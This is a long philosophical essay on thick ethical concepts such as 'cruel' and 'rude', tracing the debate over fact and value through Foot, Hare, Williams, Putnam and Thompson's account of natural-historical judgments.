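# Thick ethical concepts and the entanglement of fact and value

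## What thick concepts are and what they might show

Thick ethical concepts, such as cruel, generous, courageous and rude, are normally used to describe and evaluate something at the same time. Philosophers contrast them with thin concepts such as good, bad, right and ought, which evaluate with little or no description. From the 1950s onwards, Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch, John McDowell, Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam took thick concepts as a reason to doubt that facts and values can be neatly separated. R. M. Hare, and after him Simon Blackburn, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, and Pekka Väyrynen, replied in different ways that we can distinguish the description from the evaluation even when a single word conveys both. The dispute matters because many debates in moral philosophy assume that we can make this distinction.

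### The contrast between thick and thin

Suppose someone says that a colleague did something bad. The listener learns that the speaker disapproves but little else, since the colleague might have lied, stolen, or kicked a dog. "Selfish" and "cruel" also convey disapproval, but they tell the listener more about what happened. A selfish act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, has to involve the agent giving herself a certain priority over others. If the act was cruel, somebody suffered, and the agent wanted the suffering or did not mind it.

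Thick concepts also occur outside ethics. We use "gullible" and "open-minded" to assess how people form beliefs, "banal" to assess works of art, and "imprudent" to assess plans. Other cases are less clear. Calling something "a good knife" praises it in one specified respect, calling someone a "jerk" condemns them for certain unlikeable traits, and "artist" can mean either someone who makes sculptures for a living or someone who lives up to an ideal of what artists should be. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these expressions work in the same way as "cruel".

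Philosophers also disagree about the definition. In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) objects to calling thick concepts a mixture of evaluation and description, because this assumes two separate ingredients that have to be combined. He thinks thick concepts are wholly evaluative, as thin ones are, but more specific. Others doubt that evaluation is part of the meaning of "cruel" or "rude", and attribute it to how speakers usually use the words. The word "normally" in the definition allows for this view.

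Descriptive and evaluative terms are easier to illustrate than to define. "Square", "gold" and "wombat" are descriptive, while "good" and "wrong" are evaluative. Moral philosophers disagree about whether evaluative words express attitudes rather than state beliefs, so defining the difference that way would take a side in the dispute. Equating the descriptive with the factual would settle by definition whether evaluations can be facts, which is a question that thick concepts are meant to open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Frank Jackson, instead counts as descriptive the terms that people would generally place on the "is" side of the contrast between is and ought, and counts all the rest as evaluative. Even then, "honest" may be a borderline case. "Descriptive" in this sense means purely non-evaluative, and it leaves open whether evaluations can be facts.

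Kirchin also distinguishes a looser sense of "describe", in which people describe part of the world whenever they try to say what it is like. A person who calls a tyrant cruel may well be describing him in this sense, even if the concept of cruelty has no non-evaluative ingredient.

The extension of a word or concept is the set of things to which it correctly applies, so the extension of "square" is all the squares. Different concepts can have the same extension. For example, the concepts of water and H2O apply to the same things, but people had the concept of water long before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Several of the later arguments depend on whether some purely descriptive concept has the same extension as "cruel".

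### Where the name comes from

The adjective "thick" goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote about "thick description" in the 1960s. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz retells Ryle's example in *Thick Description* (1973). Two boys each rapidly contract the right eyelid, one in an involuntary twitch and the other to send a conspiratorial signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice. Saying that the second boy winked is a thicker description because it includes what he was trying to do. Geertz wanted to know how anthropologists understand other cultures, and for him a description was thick because it captured the culturally specific significance of such details. Neither man's usage requires a thick description to be evaluative, and a wink, for example, is not in itself good or bad.

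Bernard Williams brought the word "thick" into ethics in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples include treachery, promise, brutality and courage, which "seem to express a union of fact and value". He called the application of these concepts both world-guided and action-guiding. It is world-guided because a person can get it right or wrong, and people who have learnt a concept such as coward can agree, often spontaneously, about whether it fits a new case. It is action-guiding because a concept's applying often gives someone a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. Williams also shares some of Geertz's interest in culture. People use "chaste" only if they hold, or at least know, a certain kind of sexual morality, and a society without that morality may lack the concept.

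Williams's two labels do not cleanly separate thick concepts from thin ones. A moral realist, who believes in objective truths about right and wrong, will presumably say that "wrong" is world-guided too. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon considers the view that thick concepts are more world-guided because they have more empirical content than "right" and "ought". That fits the contrast between "bad" and "selfish", but it makes the difference look like one of degree.

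The vocabulary took a while to settle. Kirchin points out that the phrase "thin concept" never appears in Williams's 1985 book. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* warns that some writers call plainly descriptive words such as "red" thin, whereas in ethics only evaluative words count as thin or thick.

The distinction is older than the name. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare divided evaluative words into primarily and secondarily evaluative ones, according to whether their evaluative or descriptive meaning is more firmly attached. He later identified the two groups with the thin and the thick. Foot and Murdoch were working on the same topic in the 1950s. Williams recalls first hearing, at one of their seminars, the idea that it might be impossible to pick up an evaluative concept without sharing the interest behind it.

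### The is-ought gap and the fact-value dichotomy

David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a move from statements with "is" to statements with "ought" needs an explanation, since the "ought" introduces a new relation. Later philosophers turned the remark into a principle, the is-ought gap, according to which no set of purely descriptive premises validly yields an evaluative conclusion, apart from trivial cases. Williams thinks it reasonable to doubt that Hume meant all of this. The usual reasoning behind the principle is that evaluative statements commend or condemn and descriptive statements do not, so an evaluative conclusion would contain something that the premises lack. Nobody can deduce "he ought not to have done it" from "the boy pulled the cat's tail until it screamed" without a further premise, perhaps unspoken, about hurting animals.

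Williams accepts a narrower gap. He argues that an answer to "what should I do, all things considered?" never follows by logic alone from the considerations that support it, even if these include everything the agent wants and every principle she uses. She still has to judge what is most important on this occasion. But this is as true of choosing a hotel as of deciding whether to keep a promise, so it lends no particular support to a division between facts and values.

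The fact-value dichotomy is a larger thesis, about the world and our judgments of it. It holds that facts belong to the world and that values are a different kind of thing, which people attach to the facts. According to Kirchin, its defenders often counted as proper facts only the sort of thing that the natural sciences could study, and no science can measure or test for goodness. Putnam made this dichotomy his main target.

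People who accept the dichotomy tend to be non-cognitivists. Non-cognitivists hold that evaluative judgments primarily express or induce attitudes, such as desire or disapproval, or prescribe actions, and that attitudes and prescriptions cannot be true or false. A. J. Ayer's emotivism is one version of this view, and Hare's prescriptivism, which compares "ought" to an imperative, is another. Cognitivists hold that evaluative judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false.

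Someone can accept the is-ought gap and still count values as facts. G. E. Moore held a view close to this. He believed that goodness is a simple, non-natural quality that people detect by intuition and cannot define in other terms. On such a view there are facts about what is good, but nobody could deduce them even from all the descriptive facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates a strong distinction between the evaluative and the descriptive, on which evaluations cannot be factual, from a weak one, which only sorts evaluative words from the others.

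Thick concepts could undermine the fact-value dichotomy without closing the is-ought gap. If "he was cruel to the prisoners" states a fact, then at least some evaluations state facts, contrary to a strong distinction between the two. But the sentence is itself evaluative, and nobody has yet derived it from non-evaluative premises.

### Four things that "entanglement" can mean

When philosophers say that thick concepts show fact and value to be entangled, they may have any of four claims in mind.

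1. *Evaluations follow from descriptions.* Some purely descriptive statement about what a person did entails that the act was cruel, and therefore bad in a way.
2. *Applying the concept to new cases requires its evaluative outlook*, meaning the concerns and standards that give the concept its point for those who use it. Someone who could not enter into these concerns even in imagination would be unable to tell which further acts are cruel.
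3. *Establishing facts relies on values.* A historian, for example, cannot settle what a ruler did and why without some standard of what makes one account better than another.
4. *Grasping the concept brings commitment.* Whoever understands "cruel" has a stable disposition to treat the cruelty of an act as a reason against it, and to choose and judge accordingly.

These claims are easy to confuse, and an argument for one may not support the others. Suppose a guard keeps a prisoner awake for days because he enjoys watching him break down, and suppose this description entails, by its meaning alone, that the guard was cruel. Then a person with no feeling for suffering could call him cruel just by checking the description, without any evaluative outlook. She might also agree that the act was in some way bad and not care, because an entailment is a relation between statements and doesn't determine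 how people feel about them.

People call torture cruel, and also certain jokes at dinner. If no description is ever enough to determine what counts as cruel, perhaps the only way to follow their use of the word from case to case is to have a sense of why they mind. In that case the evaluative outlook is indispensable, but there is no description from which to derive the evaluation. The claim that the outlook is indispensable is even in tension with the claim that evaluation can be derived from description, since the more completely a description settles what is cruel, the less an outlook can contribute. Nor does needing to understand an outlook commit anyone to sharing it. Williams insists that an insightful observer can come to anticipate how a community uses its concept without sharing the community's values, provided that she grasps the point of the concept in imagination. He also does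 not accept McDowell's conclusions about motivation.

Understanding a thick concept could require commitment to an evaluative outlook even if people could sort the cases without it. Imagine that all cruel acts share some descriptive mark, which people discovered by investigation, much as they discovered that water is H2O. A man with no aversion to cruelty could use the mark to pick out cruel acts without mistakes. One could still hold that he does not understand the word, because understanding it requires that aversion. And since the mark is not part of what "cruel" means, nobody could deduce from it, by meaning alone, that an act was cruel.

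The claim that establishing facts requires values is the least closely related to the others. A historian who asks whether an emperor ordered a massacre has to weigh conflicting testimony, and may prefer the account that is simpler or explains more. Philosophers call such standards epistemic values. She might need them even if "cruel" had a tidy descriptive definition and most people who understood the word were indifferent to cruelty. Conversely, suppose she could establish every descriptive fact about the emperor without relying on any values. Those facts might still entail that he was cruel. It might also be true that only someone with the right outlook could recognise his cruelty in a new case, or that nobody can understand the word "cruel" and remain indifferent to cruelty.

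Section 2 covers Foot's attempt to derive evaluations from descriptions, and section 3 covers a different route from fact to value, through the way living things live. Sections 4 and 5 examine whether anyone can apply a thick concept without its evaluative outlook. Both claims depend on what a thick concept is made of, whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning, and whether thin concepts come first, which sections 6 to 8 discuss. Section 9 is about Williams's account of ethical knowledge. Sections 10 and 11 discuss the role of values in establishing facts, including scientific ones. Sections 12 and 13 examine the claim that understanding brings commitment, first in people and then in language models, which learn words like "cruel" from text.

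## Foot's arguments from rudeness and harm, and Hare's replies

R. M. Hare held that anyone who makes an evaluation commits himself to a prescription, roughly an instruction about how to act, and that accepting a description can never commit him to one. Philippa Foot disputed this view in two articles of the late 1950s. She argued that "this is rude" follows from a description of what someone did, and that nobody can decide for himself what counts as a reason in morals.

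### Hare's prescriptivism

According to Hare, a person who sincerely judges that he ought not to steal accepts an instruction not to steal, addressed to himself and everyone else. Hare (1963) remarks in *Freedom and Reason* that someone who wholeheartedly accepts a moral rule will probably live, and not only talk, differently from someone who doesn't.

Hare (1952) argues in *The Language of Morals* that facts bear on what to do only together with a principle. His example is someone who decides not to say something because it is false. This person knows that the remark would be false, and he also accepts the principle of never saying what is false, which nobody else can accept for him. Hare made no exception for words such as "rude", which both describe and condemn. In his view, a speaker who does not want to condemn can give the description without the condemnation.

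Foot (1958) was troubled by the picture of moral disagreement that comes with this view. In *Moral Arguments*, she imagines someone defending the judgment that an act was wrong because it was stealing. On this picture, if we ask him why stealing is wrong, he can only offer a more general principle, and eventually he reaches one that he simply asserts. His opponent can simply deny it, which makes all the first man's facts irrelevant. The argument then breaks down, although both men know the facts and neither has contradicted himself. Foot points out that nobody would describe other arguments this way. If a man listened to the whole case for a round earth and then asked why he should believe it, we would want to know what he thought was wrong with the case.

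Philosophers usually class Hare as a non-cognitivist because of this account. He disliked the label, and in *Off on the Wrong Foot*, a late reply to Foot, he was still explaining why he rejected it.

### From giving offence to being rude

Foot thought the usual argument for the is-ought gap was flawed. Even if all evaluations share some special feature *f*, such as expressing an attitude or implying an imperative, it follows only that no statement without *f* can mean the same as an evaluation. Such a statement might still entail an evaluation, because a conclusion may have features that its premises lack. A defender of the gap could reply that premises which entail no statement with *f* cannot entail an evaluation. That is true but trivial, since it leaves open whether premises without *f* can entail a conclusion that has it.

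The defender might add that a person can always accept the descriptive premises and deny the evaluative conclusion without contradicting himself. Foot offers "rude" as a counterexample. She counts the word as evaluative because people use it to express disapproval and to discourage behaviour, and because a speaker who calls something rude implies that, other things being equal, he would avoid doing it himself. But he can't apply it to just anything. Rude behaviour, she thinks, causes offence by indicating lack of respect. Sometimes this depends on a convention, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house, and sometimes it does not, as when one man pushes another out of the way. This gives her the inference:

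- *O*: This behaviour causes offence by indicating lack of respect.
- *R*: So this behaviour is rude.

Foot argues that no one can accept O and deny R. If someone tries to, we will ask him what sort of behaviour would be rude. Suppose he answers that a man is rude when he walks slowly up to a front door, but doesn't mean that walking slowly gives offence. He has then stopped talking about rudeness, even if he goes on using the word. Foot compares him with someone who claims to be sitting on a pile of hay and offers as evidence that his seat has four wooden legs and a hard wooden back.

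An emotivist could object that the meaning of "rude" lies in the attitude it expresses. On this view, a man thinks slow walkers rude if he feels towards them what the rest of us feel towards people who push. Foot answers that this attitude includes a belief about offence. The man could scold slow-walking children, but he could not, for example, apologise for his own slow walking as we apologise for rudeness, because he would have to admit that it had offended nobody. She concludes that asserting O is inconsistent with denying R, and that if such inconsistency is enough for entailment, an evaluation follows from a non-evaluative premise.

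Foot allows that he can avoid the argument by refusing to discuss etiquette at all. But once he accepts the question "is this rude?", he has to accept O as evidence, whatever he feels. He cannot object that believing O failed to produce the right attitude in him, because evidence, she writes, is not "a sort of medicine" that people take and then wait to see whether it works.

Whether O is purely descriptive is less clear than Foot assumes. In a segregated restaurant, white diners might take offence when a black customer sits down at the counter, and local convention might treat this as a lack of respect for them. O seems to be true of the customer, yet few people today would call him rude. Foot could say that he withheld no respect he owed the diners, but "owed" is evaluative, so the inference would no longer start from a pure description. Or she could say that he was rude and right to be,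 since she allows that a little rudeness is sometimes appropriate. O would then stay descriptive, but it would be doubtful whether calling him rude has to count against him at all.

### Slurs, lewdness and prunes

Hare replied in *Freedom and Reason* with a parallel that uses an ethnic slur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out with "kraut", a contemptuous word for Germans. If "x causes offence by indicating lack of respect" entails "x is rude", then by the same reasoning "x is a native of Germany" entails "x is a kraut". Anyone who accepts that conclusion must despise x. Anyone who knows that a person was born in Germany would then have to despise him to be consistent, which is absurd. Hare thought the two inferences were identical in form, so he concluded that something was wrong with both.

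According to Hare, people who don't share the contempt will say "German" instead. We rarely have a neutral substitute for a word like "rude", but he thought we could make one, for instance by saying "rude" in a certain tone of voice or putting it in scare quotes. A speaker who did this would accept O as true of the behaviour without condemning it.

Some philosophers doubt that slurs evaluate in the same way as thick terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore gives a version with "lewd", which is an objectionable thick term for anyone who rejects the sexual morality behind it. It also adds a further step, so that each argument ends in a thin evaluation:

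| Rudeness | Lewdness |
|---|---|
| x causes offence by indicating lack of respect. | x is an overt sexual display. |
| So x is rude. | So x is lewd. |
| So x is bad in a certain way. | So x is bad in a certain way. |

Entailment is transitive, so if each line entails the next, the top line entails the bottom one. Anyone who agreed that a dance was an overt sexual display would then have to agree that it was bad in a certain way. But a person can accept that it was a sexual display and see nothing bad in it. At most she has to grant that it was "lewd" in a neutral sense, and Hare's defenders say the same about "rude".

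This does not yet show which step fails. Someone who hates the word "prune" may always say "dried plum", but he is still eating a prune. Similarly, a person's refusal to call the dance lewd doesn't make it false that the dance is lewd. The Stanford and Internet encyclopedias both cite Foot for this comparison, but she mentions prunes in her article to draw a contrast. She says that a man who admits O but will not assert R is *not* like someone who will say "dried plum" but not "prune", because he may be rejecting the whole practice of praising and blaming people as polite or rude. She does agree that refusing to say R is different from denying it. To refute her inference, Hare needs a case in which O is true and R is false, and a person's refusal to use a word does not provide one.

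But if the prune comparison justifies the step from "overt sexual display" to "lewd", it makes the step from "lewd" to "bad in a certain way" much harder to accept. Suppose the dance is lewd, whatever anyone calls it. If lewdness entails badness, then being an overt sexual display entails it too, even if nobody had coined the word "lewd". That can't be right, because the meaning of "overt sexual display" doesn't settle disputes about sexual morality. If lewdness does not entail badness, a person can admit that the dance was lewd without condemning it. The condemnation would then come from the attitude that speakers usually convey with the word, and Foot has not shown that "rude" is any different. She identifies "rude" as evaluative by features such as expressing disapproval and discouraging behaviour, which all concern what people do when they use the word.

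Hare can then grant that a sentence containing a condemnatory word follows from a description. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains on his behalf, "He is a kraut" and "he is German" may express the same proposition, with the contempt belonging only to the word "kraut." On this view, Foot has at most bridged the is-ought gap between sentences, leaving the gap between the propositions they express intact. Whether the evaluation in "lewd" and "chaste" is part of their meaning is partly a question for linguistic tests (see section 7).

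So the derivation needs more than the oddity of accepting O and denying R. O has to be purely descriptive, and it has to guarantee by meaning alone that the behaviour is rude. "Rude" also has to be evaluative in what it states, so that "this is rude" could not be true unless the behaviour was bad in some way. These conditions are hard to meet together, and "rude" does not clearly meet them. The more firmly we insist that rude behaviour is always bad in some way, the more cases we will find, like that of the restaurant customer, in which people take offence at a lack of respect but nobody has been rude. One word that met the conditions would refute the is-ought gap, so the failure of "lewd" does not prove that every other word fails.

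### Harm and moral principles

In "Moral Arguments", Foot says she wants to show only that nobody has proved it impossible for facts to entail an evaluation. She is chiefly interested in a weaker relation, in which facts count as evidence for an evaluation without entailing it. The comparison with slurs does not undermine this weaker claim, because the offence a man causes by pushing people aside is evidence that he is rude, while his German birth is no evidence that he deserves contempt.

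Foot thinks that evidence in morals has to do with harm, benefit and importance. She says she does not know what it could mean to call something a duty without some attempt to show why it matters if people don't do it. Hare had described a man who thinks torture permissible, and whose argument with his opponent stops there. Foot asks how this man answered the objection that torture does harm. He may say that pain is good for people in the long run, but then he has to show the benefits, and he can't choose what counts as a benefit. If he counts only harm to himself, he is like a man who says in a discussion of common policy that "this will be the best thing to do" and later announces that he meant best for himself.

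She also considers a society whose members insist that nobody may run round trees left-handed or look at hedgehogs in the light of the moon, but admit that these rules are completely pointless. If holding a moral principle only meant adopting a universal rule and urging it on others, such a rule could be a basic moral principle, with nothing more to be said about it. Foot finds that very hard to believe. Her friend Mary Midgley developed the thought in *Is Moral a Dirty Word*, where she proposes that the main function of the word "moral" is to mark a certain seriousness and importance. In her view, human happiness belongs to morality because it matters so much.

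This looked to Hare like winning a moral argument by definition. In *Freedom and Reason* he complains that the naturalist, who holds that the meaning of moral judgments ties them to a certain content, tries "to make verbal legislation do the work of moral thought". Foot, who had anticipated the charge, replies that it begs the question, since if the hedgehog rule really is not a moral rule, we legislate against nobody's morality by saying so. She accepts that we could draw the boundary in the wrong place, and that a definition which excluded Nietzsche would have done so. Nietzsche wanted to increase suffering, but he connected it with strength and individuality, which we can recognise as goods, and did not recommend it on the ground that it puts lines on the human face.

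Foot seems right that a pointless rule is not a moral rule merely because people are strict about it. But this conclusion is about the word "moral", and it gives the hedgehog society no reason to change. Its members could agree that their rule is not a moral one and still obey it. Similarly, the torturer can admit that torture does harm and say that he does not care. To answer him, Foot would have to show that he has a reason to care.

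### Pride, injury and the reason to be just

She tried to do this in "Moral Beliefs", published the following year. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains, the article attacks two assumptions she found in her opponents. One is that a person can decide for himself what to treat as evidence for an evaluation. The other is that he can accept all the evidence and still refuse to evaluate. For example, he might admit that a man defended his family against a fearsome attacker, but call the man "courageous" only in inverted commas, without praising him.

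Foot uses the example of pride to argue against the idea that people choose their own evidence. A man who is proud because he believes his pumpkin won a prize can't intelligibly stay proud of the prize once he learns that someone else's pumpkin won it. To be proud of something, a person has to see it as in some way their own, and as an achievement or an advantage. Nobody can be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour without a special background, such as a stroke that has made the movement difficult. So even a feeling depends on beliefs about the facts, and a warm glow at the thought of one's hands is not enough for pride.

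Foot thinks "good" has similar limits. Suppose a man claims it is a duty to clasp one's hands three times in an hour, and praises others for doing it. She says we could not understand this as a moral judgment without some connection to human good or harm, and might take it for a game. The comparison with pride works better for moral goodness than for goodness in general. Pride requires a belief about oneself, whereas people call sunsets, knives and jokes good without having any one belief about all of them.

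In *Descriptivism*, first published in 1963, Hare (1969) replies to the revival of such arguments. Descriptivism was his name for the view, which he opposed all his life, that the meaning of moral words is, as Philosophy Now's *RM Hare 1919 2002* puts it, "exhaustively descriptive of moral features of reality". He compares philosophical mistakes to dandelions that come back every year however carefully one weeds, and says the best tool against them is still the old fork that Hume invented. If we apply it to the man who clasps his hands, we can separate what is strange from what is contradictory. People want food, company and freedom from pain, so almost everything they recommend to one another has some connection with these things. Someone who praised hand-clasping for its own sake would baffle us for that reason alone. Our bafflement therefore doesn't show that the meaning of "good" rules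 out his judgment, though we would also expect it if Foot were right.

Foot uses the example of injury to answer someone who accepts the evidence but refuses the evaluation. An injury to a hand impairs what hands do, which looks like a plain fact about the body. Yet everyone has a reason to avoid injury, because whatever people want to do, they are likely to need their hands. An injury can sometimes bring an advantage. A conscript who loses a finger may be glad to be sent home, but he would rather have gone home uninjured. Foot therefore holds that the fact of injury gives any rational person a reason, without a separate decision of principle.

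She then argues that people need the virtues much as they need their limbs. Other people can help or hinder us in almost everything we do, so each of us benefits from practices such as mutual respect and keeping promises. If so, everyone has a reason to become just, whatever they want now. She directs this argument against Thrasymachus, who claims in Plato's *Republic* that injustice is more profitable than justice.

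Phillips and Mounce, in *On Morality's having a Point* (1965), objected to basing morality on what people need to flourish, as a plant needs water. People who disagree about right and wrong, they argued, may also disagree about what counts as harm. A Jehovah's Witness who is bleeding heavily may refuse a transfusion because she believes that God forbids it. She and her doctor can agree that she will die without the blood and live with it, but disagree about which outcome would harm her more, so appealing to harm only restates their disagreement. R. W. Beardsmore, a colleague of Phillips, held a more general view. As Whittaker describes it in *R. W. Beardsmore*, our reasons in ethics end in evaluations, not in neutral facts. For example, a parent who could not sell his daughter into slavery has not worked this out from her needs.

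The objection weakens Foot's case without destroying it. A middle position, stated in a passage from the Gifford Lectures, a series on natural theology, is that people disagree about human needs only within limits, since some needs are too obvious to overlook. Even the Jehovah's Witness regards losing her life as a serious loss. But Foot cannot use the obvious cases to settle the disputed ones, where people most need an argument.

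### Foot's change of mind

A more direct difficulty for "Moral Beliefs" is that acting justly sometimes harms a person far more than it benefits him. Foot called this the problem of the tight corner. A man who could save his life by betraying a friend may agree that honest dealing is generally to his advantage and ask why he should keep to it now. She answered that we should consider the value of being a just person, not the harm he suffers from each just act taken alone. But a reason to acquire a disposition is not obviously a reason to act on it when doing so would be fatal.

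By 1972 Foot had given up her earlier belief that virtue must benefit the agent, as she says in a footnote to *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*. She argues there that moral requirements give a person reasons to act only if he has suitable interests or desires, such as a concern for other people or a love of liberty. She again compares morality to etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to a man who thinks it nonsense, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to obey it. In the same way, she says, a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to follow its rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

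Critics feared that this would leave morality defenceless. Foot answered that people can simply care about the suffering of others, and that this is what we hope for in a charitable person anyway. She remarked that during the siege of Leningrad, only the loyalty that citizens happened to feel stood between the city and the Germans, and that this thought did not make them panic.

Foot adds in the footnote that she believes the rest of "Moral Beliefs" can stand, which leaves in place her claim that moral judgments must have some connection with human good and harm. In her example of injury, the facts that showed a man was injured also gave him a reason to care. On her 1972 view, the facts may still show that a man is cruel or unjust, whatever he thinks, but he may have no reason to care.

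Not everyone thinks Foot had to retreat from her early view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot*, she explained that the view failed over justice, because a just person must be ready to act against his own interests. Gavin Lawrence pointed out in 1995 that "Moral Beliefs" had already allowed for this by defending justice as a benefit in general, not in every case. Foot never showed that this defence was illegitimate.

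Foot later came to think that both attempts had failed for the same reason. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she calls the rationality of justice a fence at which she had repeatedly fallen, because she had taken it for granted that a person's reasons must be based on his desires. In her later work, she drops that assumption and evaluates human beings, like other living things, as members of their kind.

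## Natural goodness: evaluating living things as members of a kind

Foot set out her final view in *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she argues that we judge a person's will much as we judge an owl's eyes or a tree's roots, by what living things of that kind need. If she is right, facts about human life supply a standard for judging human beings without anyone having to add an attitude or principle of their own. Her argument depends on a peculiarity in how we talk about kinds of living things, which she worked out with her graduate student Michael Thompson.

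Even judgments about plants are a problem for Hare and the emotivists. Land explains in *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot (1920–2010)* that if calling something good always means approving or recommending it, then a judgment about an organism's traits would have to concern the traits one should choose if one were that organism. Foot found this absurd. A forester who says that an oak has good roots isn't recommending those roots to anyone.

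### How natural-historical judgments work

Thompson's *The Representation of Life* (1995) takes its main example from nature documentaries. A narrator says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring, while the film shows one mother with three. If these cubs die, the film-maker can use a different family for the summer scenes without deceiving anyone, although the same substitution would be a fraud in a biography of one bobcat. The narrator is describing the bobcat as a kind, and the animals on screen merely illustrate the description.

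Thompson calls such statements natural-historical judgments. He gives their standard form as "the S is F" or "the S does F", where "S" names a kind of living thing, or life form. A sentence of the same form can also describe an individual. Someone who says in alarm that "the domestic cat has three legs" is probably talking about one particular cat.

Natural-historical judgments are general, but they are not claims about every member of a kind, or even about most members. Human beings shed their milk teeth, although some people keep a few. The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die long before they could breed. Lott points out in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that it would still be true that the Asian elephant has four legs even if a disease left every living one missing a leg.

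Statements about "the S" also differ in logic from statements about "most S's". From "the S is F" and "the S is G", we can infer that the S is both F and G. The same inference fails with "most", since if 60 cats in 100 are F and 60 are G, as few as 20 may be both. Thompson notes that by combining enough true judgments about the bobcat, we could arrive at a true description of it that no actual bobcat has ever fully met.

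Thompson argues that "bobcats breed in spring" can't just mean that every bobcat will breed in spring if nothing interferes, because we can't tell what counts as interference without already knowing how bobcats live. Cubs die if their mother leaves them alone, and grow up if she nurses them. The only reason we don't count her nursing as interference is that we know bobcats nurse their young. Caterpillars, by contrast, need no care from their mothers.

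He also thinks we rely on such knowledge whenever we describe an individual as doing anything living things do. A bacterium reproduces by dividing, but when a cell in a condor's wing divides, the condor is growing or maintaining itself. Nobody could tell reproduction from growth by looking at the division alone. So, in Thompson's view, judging an animal by its kind does not impose an outside standard on it, because we already rely on knowledge of its kind to understand the animal.

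### From a kind to a defect

Thompson adds the rule that if the S is F, and this S is not F, then this S is defective in not being F. This is too broad. Because the heart makes a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, the rule would make a silent heart defective, even if it pumped normally and had nothing wrong with it. As Millum (2006) explains in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, Foot noticed this problem and fixed it by counting only features that play a part in the life of the kind. For plants and animals, this means a part in development, self-maintenance or reproduction.

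In a conversation with Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, she compares two birds. A peacock needs the colours of his tail to get a mate, so a drab peacock is defective. A blue tit without its patch of blue is merely unusual, because as far as Foot knows the patch does nothing for it. Her reasoning about an owl with poor sight would run as follows:

1. The owl lives by hunting at night.
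2. It needs good night vision to find its prey.
3. This owl sees badly in the dark.
4. So this owl has defective sight.

The standard varies with the kind, so an inability to tell red from green is a defect in a person but not in a cat. A zoo owl fed by a keeper may get by without night vision, but Foot would still call its sight defective because she judges animals by the normal life of their species, not by their individual circumstances. She admits that this distinction isn't sharp. Foxes that move into towns have less need of speed, for example, so what counts as a defect in a fox may change.

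### Whether the first premise is already evaluative

This inference takes us from fact to value only if "the owl lives by hunting at night" is a purely factual statement. It looks like zoology, but Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, suggested that "the horse is a four-legged animal" might mean that all *properly constituted* horses have four legs, and "properly" sounds evaluative.

Thompson rejects this analysis. If a properly constituted horse is one that is as it should be in every respect, there has probably never been one. Any statement about all the members of an empty class is trivially true, so it would be just as true that all properly constituted horses have wings. Saying that every horse *ought* to have four legs also fails, since in certain moods people will agree that every cockroach ought to die. To exclude that sort of "ought", we have to say that the animal ought to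 have four legs considering that it is a horse, which relies on the statement about the kind that we were trying to explain. Thompson concludes that natural-historical judgments are factual, and that we should explain natural defects in terms of them, not the other way round.

On his view, the premises about the owl are descriptive and the conclusion is evaluative. We can replace the word "needs" with the claim that owls without night vision catch too little to live and breed. But this apparent counterexample to the is-ought gap depends on a rule of inference that Thompson uses to define natural defects, and a definition can't establish whether such defects matter. A tick that cannot pierce skin is defective, and the dog it fails to bite is better off. We might say that the defect is bad for the tick, but nobody has a reason to correct it. If "defective" only means lacking what the kind needs,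 it follows from the facts, but it doesn't yet guide anyone's choices, which is what Hare thought evaluations do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Foot differently, as holding that nobody can understand something as a living thing without taking a normative view of it. On this reading, to see that a fern is growing, we need some idea of how it ought to grow, so that we can tell its own growth from a growth caused by blight. A rubbish heap also gets bigger, but there is no way it ought to grow. If this is Foot's view, the inference about the owl starts from premises that are already evaluative, and so leaves the is-ought gap intact. The view would be a greater problem for the fact-value dichotomy, because "The owl hunts at night" is an ordinary field-guide fact, and if it also sets a standard for owls, then some facts are evaluative.

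### Promises and practical reason

Foot thinks that moving from evaluating animals to evaluating people is no bigger a leap than moving from plants to animals. She tells Voorhoeve that animals with a taste for alcohol and a steady supply would probably drink themselves to death. Human beings can know what drink does to them and hold back, so they can develop temperance. They need it much as deer need to be swift. People also have capacities that other animals lack, including language, imagination and a will, and each of these can be defective.

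Foot follows Elizabeth Anscombe on promises. People need one another's help, often from those they can neither force nor watch. A promise lets one person bind another's will, and much of what is good in human life depends on this. A man who stops treating his promise as a reason once keeping it becomes inconvenient therefore lacks something that human beings need, and Foot would call his will defective, like the owl's sight. On this account, "dishonest" and "cruel" name defects of the will as "lame" names a defect of the leg, although we blame people for being cruel and not for being lame.

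In 1972 Foot had said that such a man might have no reason to change. She told Voorhoeve that she gave up this view under the influence of the philosopher Warren Quinn, who asked why anyone should prize practical rationality if a despicable act can be rational. Foot came to think that philosophers usually work backwards, first defining rationality, for example as getting as much as possible of what one wants, and then trying to show that acting justly is rational. One of her test cases is a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose to die rather than serve in the SS. She thinks his choice did not have to be in his interest to be rational, and that we should give up any theory that makes its rationality look doubtful.

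Voorhoeve finds it hard to see why a man who cares nothing for morality should count as irrational. Foot answers with a young smoker who doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years, though he does care about being well dressed at forty. Surely he is being silly. But if he is ignoring a real reason, then reasons don't all depend on what a person now cares about. Foot thinks it then becomes hard to count imprudence as a defect without counting injustice too, since human beings need both prudence and justice. This inference seems hasty, because the smoker will probably mind having cancer when it comes, whereas a thief may never mind what he did to his victim. If a person's reasons came from everything he will ever care about, the smoker would have a reason to stop and the thief might not.

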